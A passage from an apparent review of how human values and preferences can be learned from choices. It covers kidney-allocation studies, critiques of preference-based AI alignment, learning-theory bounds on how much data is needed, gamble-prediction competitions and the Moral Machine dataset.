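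### The same question, ten times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the first study, the descriptions listed how many decades of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants did up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to notice.

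The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82, but the results come only from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Stability was the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so choosing patient A eight times out of ten gives 80%. This measure can make choices look more stable than they are, because someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59% on average over 20 repeats.

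Three of the six pairs were designed to be easy, and in the second study the answers to these were at least 99% stable. The other three divided the participants, and their average stability was between 86% and 88%. In one of them, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer, among other differences. The paper's abstract gives a rate of change of 10 to 18% for controversial pairs, but its tables show 12 to 14% for these three and 10% for the only pair in the first study that really split opinion. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, and some participants' consistency on the hard pairs was close to chance.

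Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On each of the three hard pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. How close the choice was mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated feature weights for each participant with the Bradley-Terry model and found that people wavered more between patients with similar weighted scores. For the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. Some of this correlation may be automatic, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights, and wavering over a pair tends to shrink its estimated gap.

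Noisy rationality predicts this pattern. With β = 1, someone who always assigns one option 1.8 more utility than the other will pick it 86% of the time, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone's values changed. To look for changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of the pairs. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simulated chooser that followed fixed rules perfectly, the predictions matched for about 88%.

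Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people decide differently from one session to the next. But the simulated chooser never made a random error, and a person with constant weights who made some random errors would probably also fall short of 88%. Models of different people agreed on 73 to 75% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had more data.

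Whatever the cause of the instability, a single answer is least reliable in close calls, and an analyst has to ask about those to find out how many extra years of life make up for two years of waiting. Easy pairs show little more than that people prefer many extra years to a few. The participants also had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might waver more or less than they did.

People who rate chatbot answers have similar trouble when two answers are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a very small sample, and excluding the "slightly better" judgments discards the comparisons that would show how people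 trade one quality off against another.

### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of decision. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which features should count, and talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were hard cases from the earlier study, and the participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

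Some participants' methods fit a weighted sum. One participant gave one patient three points and the other two, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. But half of the participants used thresholds or something similar, which a weighted sum doesn't fit. One argued that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, and so counted only whether a patient had dependents at all. A weighted sum over the number of dependents can't represent this rule, because it adds as much for the second child as for the first. Several participants ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

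Two participants said that dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. For these participants, the weight on one feature depends on the value of another, which a fixed weighted sum cannot represent. An analyst who knows about such habits can fix the model by adding features such as "has any dependents" or "has young dependents". But even six features make 15 pairs that might interact, and different people would need different additions.

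Another participant looked first at years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. This participant would choose A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the first patient in each pair has more dependents. But they would choose C over A, because eight years is not close. No utility function can represent this cycle of choices, whatever features are added. The same is true of a neural network that gives each patient a single score, as reward models do with chatbot answers.

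People also made the same choice for different reasons. Some counted past drinking against a patient because they expected a drinker to take poor care of the new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for their past drinking. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker, but they might disagree about a patient who has been sober for ten years. If the data include no such patient, an analyst could give both groups the same weight on drinking and would then be wrong about one of them.

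Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then took them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some wanted more information first. A model fitted to all of a person's answers treats a change of mind as noise and averages the earlier view with the later one. If the later view is more considered, ignoring the early answers would be better than averaging them in. But deciding that it is more considered requires a normative assumption, since another conversation might have changed the person's mind back.

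### Answers from people who are undecided

Most surveys of this kind force people to choose. Suppose 100 people split evenly between patients A and B. Fifty may be sure about A and 50 about B, or all 100 may have no idea and pick at random. A model fitted to the pooled answers estimates a utility gap of zero in both cases. Any decision in the first case goes against the convictions of half the group, while most people in the second might be happy with a coin toss.

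*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from earlier experiments in which people could choose patient A, patient B or a coin toss. People chose the coin toss about equally often in most scenarios. If indecision came only from close calls, we would expect it to cluster around them, so some people may object to ranking one life above another. Dickerson and colleagues argue that indecision is more than noise and can reflect an unresolved moral conflict. They also distinguish several grounds for it: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or the person needs more information (the only one of these that is a reason to find out more).

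They then tested whether language models could learn to predict when people are undecided. The well-known models they tried, released in 2024 and 2025, hardly ever chose the coin. Four smaller open models chose it often after being trained on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and the best model's accuracy on held-out answers rose from 45% to 66%. But over 60% of the trained models' undecided answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. Part of the reason may be that the prompts described only the task and the two patients, not the person whose answer was being predicted, and people probably differ in what they find hard.

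In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave almost random answers when asked about the same issue months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that chatbot raters also answer without having an opinion, especially on questions of value. They distinguish these *non-attitudes* from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference carries some information, but it can depend on how the question is worded. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

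Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. They object that the model treats this rater exactly like one who has no view, or one who picks A whenever it comes first. Repeating the question can identify the rater with no view, and swapping the order of the options can identify the one influenced by order. Neither check detects a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive, because that rater's answers may be consistent.

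### From Sen to the critics of alignment

Even when someone has a settled preference, it may not show what they value. This objection goes back to a dispute over Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. Older economic theories started from preferences with some content, such as a desire for pleasure, and derived choices from them. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way to represent them.

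The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists use a single preference ordering to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest, how well off she is and what she thinks ought to happen, though these can all differ. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, summarize the three motives Sen distinguished. People act from self-interest when they pursue their own welfare and it depends only on what they themselves enjoy. They act from sympathy when other people's welfare affects their own, and from commitment when they do something because they think it right, even if it leaves them worse off. For example, a person who campaigns against torture because she can't bear to think of it acts partly from sympathy, but if the thought doesn't trouble her and she campaigns because she believes torture is wrong, she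 acts from commitment.

A man who visits his mother every Sunday may enjoy it, or he may go because he feels he owes it to her. An assistant that infers from his visits that he enjoys them might arrange another on Wednesdays to please him. An assistant that has learned he would rather stay at home might find him an excuse not to go, which is no better if he thinks he ought to go.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen went further and argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. Erna, the dinner guest who left the last apple, seems inconsistent until we know that she is being polite. An analyst who relied on consistency alone would mistake her politeness for an error.

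In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these arguments to AI. They say that "preference" is a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Values such as honesty, beauty or health are thick, because calling something honest or beautiful describes it as well as praising it. A rater may prefer a less accurate answer because it is kinder. The record includes her ranking but not her reason, so it is a poor guide to what she would want from an answer about the dose of a medicine.

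Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the completeness condition, because people can't always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may find neither better, yet not regard them as equally good. Suppose the secure option now comes with an extra $100 a year. If she had regarded the two as equally good, she would now prefer the secure one, but she may be just as torn as before. No utility function can represent this, because it must rank one option above the other or score them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences of this kind.

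A third objection is that a reward function can only take account of what the description of the situation includes. Visiting a friend in hospital is different if you promised to go, but the function assigns both visits the same reward if the description omits the promise. This is more a practical problem than a deep one, because the analyst can add promises to the description, though she has to think of them first.

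As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. People judge the options by several separate standards, then weigh the results against each other as far as they can, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and then choose. Decisions alone may contain too little information to recover all this, so the researchers suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from text roughly how people use words like "honest" and "helpful". This is a proposal for research, and it worsens the ambiguity problem of earlier models because it has more hidden parts to infer from the same behaviour.

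### What alignment papers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far researchers in the field address such questions. They started from four highly cited papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

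By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximization. Only 9% based values on principles.

All four starting papers deal with training on human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The audit can't show how common the practice is in alignment research as a whole, and it includes nothing published after 2024. The readers also disagreed a good deal. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the figures in their table average 70%. On whether a paper defined values, pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

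A paper can also leave values undefined without confusing them with preferences. As Smart and colleagues note, the InstructGPT paper said its method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### The case for relying on choices

Many choices are easier than the hard kidney cases. People were almost perfectly consistent on the easy kidney cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. The objections apply mainly to ambitious value learning and to chatbot training on contested questions.

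The usual reply to Sen is that choices are evidence about values and do not define them. Russell's proposal already treats choices this way, since it allows for people who act against their own goals. This is a good answer to the charge that alignment researchers must equate choice with welfare. A man who visits his mother out of duty cares about his obligations, and a machine meant to serve what people care about should count duty as well as pleasure. But his visits don't show whether he goes out of duty or for pleasure, and the machine needs to know. It would have to ask him, and assume that he answers honestly and understands his own motives.

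Another reply is that noise averages out. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. Developers can also ask several people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of ratings of text and speech, found that moderately reliable ratings required three or four raters per item and that good reliability cost about nine times as much as a single rating. Averaging works well for slips and passing moods but does little for someone who gives her usual answer 55% of the time, because the majority of three then matches it only 57% of the time.

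Averaging more ratings also fails when the errors tend to go in the same direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those raters may have held unusual but real opinions. But if they answered at random, they pulled the average towards the middle of the scale, and if the wording swayed them, they pulled it in the direction the wording favoured. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected either error.

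Defenders can also point out that people's accounts of their values are flawed too. In the kidney interviews, many participants said that weighing the features came closest to how they decided, but those asked about their weights could give only relative ones. Many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people gave may differ from what actually moved them. These flaws are a good reason not to replace choices with interviews, but they don't rule out using both, and Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys.

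None of these replies helps with options that a person can't compare. More answers from her would only measure how often she happens to pick each one. The model has to change, and one alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is to give each option a range of utilities. If the democratic country's range is 2 to 6 and the secure one's is 3 to 5, neither ranks above the other. Raising the second range by 0.1 for the extra $100 leaves them unranked, as it should. To estimate such ranges, researchers need surveys that let people decline to choose. A machine that acts on the result also needs a rule for unranked options, such as leaving the decision to the person.

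## How many decisions are needed

A dataset can be too small in two ways. It can have too few answers to the same question, so chance errors distort the estimate (noise). It can also cover too few different questions, so the analyst has to guess how people would have answered the others (poor coverage). More data can fix one problem without fixing the other. For example, another thousand choices between A and B would give a very precise estimate of the gap between them but no information about C.

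### Too few answers

The person who picked A eight times in ten had an estimated utility gap of 1.39, with β = 1. How uncertain that estimate is depends on how often she picked each option:

standard error = √(1/(times she chose A) + 1/(times she chose B))

The standard error here is √(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.79. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −0.16 to 2.94. At the lower end she slightly prefers B, and at the upper end she would choose A 95% of the time. So ten choices aren't enough to rule out that she is indifferent. The formula is rough for so few choices, but an exact calculation gives the same conclusion.

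If she had picked A 800 times in 1,000, the standard error would be 0.079 and the interval would run from 1.23 to 1.54. A hundred times as many answers make the interval ten times narrower, and halving its width takes four times as many answers.

Close calls need far more answers than clear preferences do. If someone picks A 80% of the time, 13 answers are enough for the interval to exclude zero. If the true gap is 0.1, they pick A 52.5% of the time, and excluding zero takes about 1,540 answers, even if the estimate equals the true gap. As in the kidney studies, close calls are the questions an analyst most needs answered.

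Nobody will answer one question 1,540 times, and anyone who did would soon repeat earlier answers from memory. Researchers usually pool answers from many people instead, which reduces the noise, but the result describes the group rather than any one member.

### Too few questions

A kidney survey that uses five features, with 5, 4, 4, 6 and 6 possible levels, can describe 5 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 2,880 different patients, who form 4,145,760 pairs. At 60 questions a session and one session a day, a participant would need 189 years to compare every pair.

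If we know which direction of each feature counts in a patient's favour, we don't need to ask about pairs in which one patient is at least as good as the other on all five features. But these make up only 16% of the pairs. The other 3.5 million involve a trade-off.

The way out is to assume a formula. If utility is a weighted sum of the five features, only five weights are unknown, and ten sessions supply 120 answers for each. The fitted formula then gives an answer for every pair, although the participant has seen at most one in 7,000 of them. Weaker assumptions leave more to estimate:

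| What the analyst assumes | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Each feature counts in proportion to its level | 5 |
| Each level of each feature has its own weight | 20 |
| As above, plus interactions between any two features | 178 |
| Each patient has a utility, with no formula behind it | 2,879 |
| Each pair is a separate matter | 4,145,760 |

People in the kidney interviews needed different rows of this table. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents fits the second row but not the first. Someone who counts dependents only for young patients needs the third row, and the participant whose choices could form a cycle needs the last. With 600 answers, an analyst can estimate the first two rows well and the third badly, but cannot estimate the last two.

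So the analyst has to choose between imprecise weights and a formula that may be too simple. A short formula gives narrow intervals for the weights, but those intervals assume the formula is right. If a participant actually decides by a threshold, fitting the formula will still produce precise weights, and more sessions will make them more precise without making them correct.

Poor coverage can prevent us from learning even the five weights in the formula. Suppose that in every question the patient with more years to gain also has more dependents. We could then learn how much the two features matter together, but not how much each matters alone. A thousand more questions of the same sort would not help, but a few in which the patient with more years to gain has fewer dependents would. Survey designers can add such questions, while researchers who study recorded behaviour can only use the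 choices that people happened to face.

### How much a theory can fit

The number of unknowns in the right-hand column of the table is also each assumption's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a theory is.

Suppose that the commuter's utility is a weighted sum of minutes and hills, and that each weight may be positive or negative. We ask her whether she would rather ride for 20 minutes or 25 on a flat road, and whether she would rather have a hill or no hill on a 20-minute ride. Some pair of weights fits each of the four possible combinations of answers, even the one in which she prefers the longer ride and the hill, so her answers can't refute the theory.

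With a third question, her answers can contradict the theory. We offer her a flat ride of 20 minutes or a hilly one of 25. If she preferred the shorter ride and the flat ride before, the theory predicts that she will take the flat ride now. If she takes the hilly one, no weights fit all three answers (leaving ties aside). Any three questions have at least one combination of answers that no weights fit. The VC dimension of the theory is therefore two, the largest number of questions for which each combination of answers has weights that fit it. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes the VC dimension as the largest sample size for which a theory is "never falsifiable".

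A theory that can fit any answers to a set of questions has not predicted any of those answers. This is why the fourth row of the table requires so many decisions. If we allow any ranking of the 2,880 patients, we could list them and ask the participant to compare each one with the next. Some ranking will fit whatever she answers to these 2,879 questions, so we could only find that no ranking fits her choices by asking a further question. With infinitely many options, such as every possible amount of money, the list never ends and the VC dimension is infinite.

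Making a theory of choice under uncertainty more flexible can raise its VC dimension from small to infinite. Under expected utility, a bet on a horse race is worth the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by the probability of winning it. This theory has a small VC dimension. A popular generalization, max-min expected utility, describes a cautious person who has several estimates of the horses' chances and judges each bet by the estimate that makes it worth least. Basu and Echenique prove that its VC dimension is infinite with three or more horses. Intuitively, each additional estimate makes the theory more flexible, and the person may have any number of them. With two horses, extra estimates don't keep adding flexibility, because only the highest and lowest estimates of one horse's chances matter.

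Economists introduced the generalization because people do avoid bets with unknown odds. But an analyst who adopts it to be more realistic can no longer count on a finite number of choices to identify a person's preferences. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, an earlier paper on the same question, interprets this as a risk of overfitting, or fitting chance features of the sample along with the person's preferences.

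A little added structure keeps the dimension finite. For people who may discount payments over T periods in any way, *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) puts the dimension between T − 1 and T + 1, which is roughly the number of periods.

### From fitting to predicting

Afriat's method builds a utility function for any shopper whose purchases contain no contradictions. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012), Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that such a function takes as much space to write down as the purchases it explains, so it tends to overfit. They cite a 2006 proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no finite number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions of the next ones if we assume only that people like having more.

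We can predict purchases once we restrict the utility function. Suppose each good has a fixed value per unit and the shop has a limited stock. The shopper then buys all she can of the good that gives her the most value per pound before moving on to the next. If cheese costs £2 and bread £1, and she buys all the cheese first, a cheese is worth at least two loaves to her. If cheese rises to £3 the next week while bread stays at £1, and she starts with the bread, a cheese is worth at most three loaves. We can now predict which she will buy first whenever a cheese costs less than two or more than three times as much as a loaf. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds of this kind for every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase.

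For n goods and an error rate of ε, the number of purchases their algorithm needs grows roughly as n²/ε. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to n/ε and showed that no method can do better in general. With 100 goods and a 1% error rate, that cuts the number of purchases from about a million to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A seller who can set prices freely needs even fewer, because they can choose each new price to split the remaining range.

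By the same rule of thumb, learning to predict 95% of answers in the kidney survey would take on the order of 5/0.05 = 100 questions with the five-weight formula and 58,000 if any ranking were possible. These estimates assume that the answers contain no errors. Noisy answers raise the numbers, because standard bounds then grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

These are guarantees of *probably approximately correct* learning. With high probability, a utility function learned from the sample will predict most new choices correctly if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. If we have only seen a shopper choose cheese at £2 to £3, the bounds don't guarantee that we can predict what she would do in a famine. The bounds also cover the worst case, so they are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much data a project will need. Large neural networks, for example, often predict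 well with far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest.

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) ask the more basic question of when extra data lead to the right answer at all. Like Afriat's theorem, their result has to exclude total indifference, because it fits any choices. They assume that whenever someone likes x at least as much as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the preference is strict. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, any preferences that keep fitting the data converge to the person's true preferences as the number of choices grows.

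Chambers and colleagues' result for people who make mistakes assumes much less than noisy rationality does. The person only has to choose the better option more than half the time, and the analyst doesn't need to know her error rates. The estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest of her choices, and they derive how fast it converges. Because the method assumes so little, it gives a ranking but, unlike the 8-in-10 calculation, doesn't use her error rate to measure the gaps between options. It also fails for anyone who usually gives in to temptation.

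Getting from the ranking to a utility function takes another step. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger datasets without approaching the function that produced the choices, even if, in theory, only one such function represents the person's preferences. For choices about money, the paper proves that this problem goes away if people always prefer a bet that pays more whatever happens. Honesty and fairness have no agreed scale on which more is always better.

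### Competitions to predict choices between gambles

The theorems do not establish how much data is needed to learn values from real people's choices. The best evidence comes from choices between gambles, such as $10 for certain or a 30% chance of $40, because researchers can generate as many different problems as they like and pay participants according to their choices.

In two public competitions, CPC15 and CPC18, teams predicted what share of people would choose each gamble in problems the teams had not seen. The problems included 14 classic cases in which people depart from the standard theory. Participants faced each problem 25 times and, after the first five choices, saw what both gambles had paid. In some problems the experimenters hid the probabilities of one gamble.

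Sources give different counts of the problems, and the safer count comes from the organizers of CPC18. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), which they co-wrote, lists 270 problems: 150 from CPC15, 60 new ones that teams could also use for training, and 60 for the final test. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives 90 problems for CPC15 and 210 for CPC18. The 210 matches the organizers' training set, and the 90 probably leaves out the 60 problems that CPC15 used for its own test.

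General-purpose machine learning did badly with so few problems. Bourgin and colleagues list the mean squared error (MSE) on CPC15 for four common methods that were given only the payoffs and probabilities participants saw. The best had an MSE of 0.055, or a typical error of about 23 percentage points. BEAST, a psychological model, had an MSE of 0.0099, or about 10 points. BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes, and that they sometimes imagine the worst case or treat all outcomes as equally likely.

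CPC18 had a similar result. Of the 20 submissions, 19 used some behavioural theory, and the one that didn't came 16th. The winner was a machine-learning method that took BEAST's predictions as one of its inputs. A purely psychological model came second, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The organizers also expressed accuracy as an *equivalent number of observations*, the number of people we would have to observe in a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7 and the theory-free entry scored 15.2. The winning model, which had no data on these problems, therefore predicted about as well as the average choice of 24 participants per problem.

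Some theories were much less useful. Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with *cumulative prospect theory*, the leading account in behavioural economics, in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. On problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2. Prospect theory scored 7.2 with random noise in its choices and 0.97 without it, which made the version without noise slightly less useful than asking one person.

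### A test set can also be too small

Sixty test problems were too few to rank the entries. The organizers found that 14 submissions were not significantly worse than the winner.

Bourgin and colleagues showed how large this problem is with a much bigger dataset, choices13k. They collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 choice problems from workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with an average of 16 people per problem. Each worker received 75 cents plus a tenth of the winnings from one randomly selected problem, so the stakes were low. They excluded anyone who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

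They then drew 100 random samples of 210 problems from this dataset and measured BEAST's error on each. The error varied widely between samples, even though the model and the population stayed the same. With samples of about 6,500 problems, it was nearly constant. This is expected from sampling theory, because an average over 210 problems varies five to six times as much as one over 6,500. An average over 60 varies almost twice as much as one over 210. A developer who tests two models of human choice on a few dozen problems may therefore pick the worse one by chance and base every later inference about values on it.

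The large dataset also shows how a flexible model improves with more data. A neural network trained on 1% of the training problems, about 100 of them, had an MSE of 0.039. Trained on all of them, about 10,400, it had an MSE of 0.0095, and its typical error fell from 20 percentage points to 10. Training the network on a psychological model's predictions beforehand greatly reduces the number of human decisions it needs. Linear regression, which predicts choices from a weighted sum of the payoffs and probabilities, had an MSE of 0.040 with the full training set, about the same as the network trained on 1% of it. Its errors came from the formula, not from a shortage of data.

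### The best theory depends on the amount of data

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 problems from this dataset to compare families of theories in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Economists usually pick a particular curve for the utility of money. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network find the best curve, but built each theory's structure into the network. The expected utility model, for instance, still had to multiply each payoff's utility by its probability and add up the results. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on the remaining thousand or so, averaging the results over 50 runs.

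The learned utility curve looked much like the ones economists had proposed, with each extra dollar worth less than the one before, and it predicted choices better than any of them. A quarter of the data was enough to learn this curve. It predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of problems. Letting the network also distort the probabilities, as in the original prospect theory, raised this to 82.3%.

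The ranking of the theories changed with the size of the dataset. On samples as small as those of earlier experiments, cumulative prospect theory beat the original version, which may be why the cumulative version became popular. With more data, the original version did better. BEAST beat every other model on small samples but fell behind the most flexible network on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers never had enough data to support complicated ones. For value learning, a choice model's success on a few hundred problems is therefore weak evidence that people choose the way it describes.

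The same pattern has appeared outside gambles. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) describes a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 simple two-player games. The network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories.

Theory can still be useful when data are plentiful. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) used two large datasets to test the hybrid that won CPC18. It predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and generalised well to new experimental settings. BEAST alone was no longer the most accurate model, but its predictions were still useful as an input.

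### One utility or many

The most accurate model in Peterson and colleagues' comparison was a network with no built-in theory, which predicted the majority's choice in 84.8% of problems. It could value a gamble differently depending on the gamble it was paired with, and allowing this improved predictions more than any other change in the comparison.

This is a problem for the methods described earlier, which give each option a single number. We predicted that someone would choose A over C 94% of the time by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. That calculation is valid only if B has the same value whether it is compared with A or with C. If it doesn't, choices between pairs that nobody has been asked about are much harder to predict, and the data have to cover pairs of options instead of single options.

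One explanation is that people's utilities stay the same but they make fewer errors when a comparison is easy, so β changes from pair to pair. Some evidence fits this, since simpler theories did particularly badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Peterson and colleagues then built a more interpretable model that switches between two utility curves depending on the pair. One treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. This model reached 84.2%, and switching between the curves contributed more to its accuracy than any other effect of context. That suggests that values shift too, although choices alone can't fully separate a change in utilities from a change in errors.

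Pooling could also make stable values look unstable. Suppose one person ranks three gambles A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is stable, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. The main results concern the share of a group making each choice, so part of the effect of context could come from differences between people. Peterson and colleagues checked this by adjusting their model to individual participants. The adjusted model predicted their choices slightly better than prospect theory did, with an MSE of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

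The findings are therefore stronger evidence against a single utility function with a single β for a whole population than against stable utilities within one person. A single utility for each payoff already predicted the majority's choice in 81% of problems, and removing all structure from the model improved this by only three to four percentage points, so the simple model may be good enough for a system that recommends savings accounts.

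### Forty million moral decisions

The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. The game collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries and territories, the largest public dataset of moral judgments. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 12.5 million decisions about an empty car that had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It fit several models to 80% of these decisions and tested the models on the rest.

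The simplest model gave every character the same weight, whether a girl, a doctor or a dog, and predicted 57.1% of decisions. Giving each of the 20 kinds of character its own weight raised this to 73.2%. Adding penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve raised it to 76.3%. A neural network with the same information reached 77.4%.

The network outperformed the weighted sums only in large samples. With as many decisions as a big laboratory experiment collects, the weighted sums predicted very well and the network did poorly. The network kept improving until it had more than 100,000 decisions, by which point it had overtaken the weighted sums. They hardly improved with more data, because relatively few decisions are enough to fit a model with 22 weights.

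Their longer paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), also estimates how much more accurate a model could become. Always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma would be correct for 80.4% of decisions. This figure is slightly too high because the same answers are used to make the predictions and to check them. The remaining fifth of the decisions reflects disagreement and error, which no model can predict from the dilemma alone.

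Some individual results were unreliable even with large samples. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise, but ordinary sampling error would move a share based on 649 answers by only three or four points, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the game recorded the answers. Both the network and the weighted sum predicted a share below 20%, because they had learned from the similar dilemmas. A model that pools information across questions can therefore be more accurate than the data on a single question.

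The same pooling also made the weighted sum inaccurate in another dilemma. The car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a cat that is crossing legally. People saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the weighted sum predicted 41%, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Those penalties were estimated very precisely from millions of decisions, but the weighted sum wrongly applied them equally to choices between a human and an animal and choices between humans.

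The weighted sum made errors of this size even though the network was only about one percentage point more accurate on average. Agrawal and colleagues found these errors by looking for dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most. They then added terms to the weighted sum for six kinds of comparison, such as humans against animals and old against young, which raised its accuracy to 77.1%, almost equal to the network's. With only a few thousand decisions, they would have had little reason to look for the errors, because the weighted sum was the better model at that size.

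## Using prior knowledge where decisions are few

One session of the Moral Machine has 13 questions, which is too few to estimate separately how much a player values each of the game's 20 kinds of character. An analyst can still make a reasonable guess by adding information from elsewhere, such as a psychological theory or other people's answers. Statisticians use the word *prior* for the assumptions an estimate starts from, before the analyst considers the person's own choices.

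### Starting from a psychological theory

Bourgin and colleagues gave a network a head start from BEAST, the psychological model that had beaten general-purpose networks in the CPC15 competition:

1. They generated about 100,000 new gambling problems and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble. This needed no participants.
2. They trained the network to reproduce BEAST's predictions.
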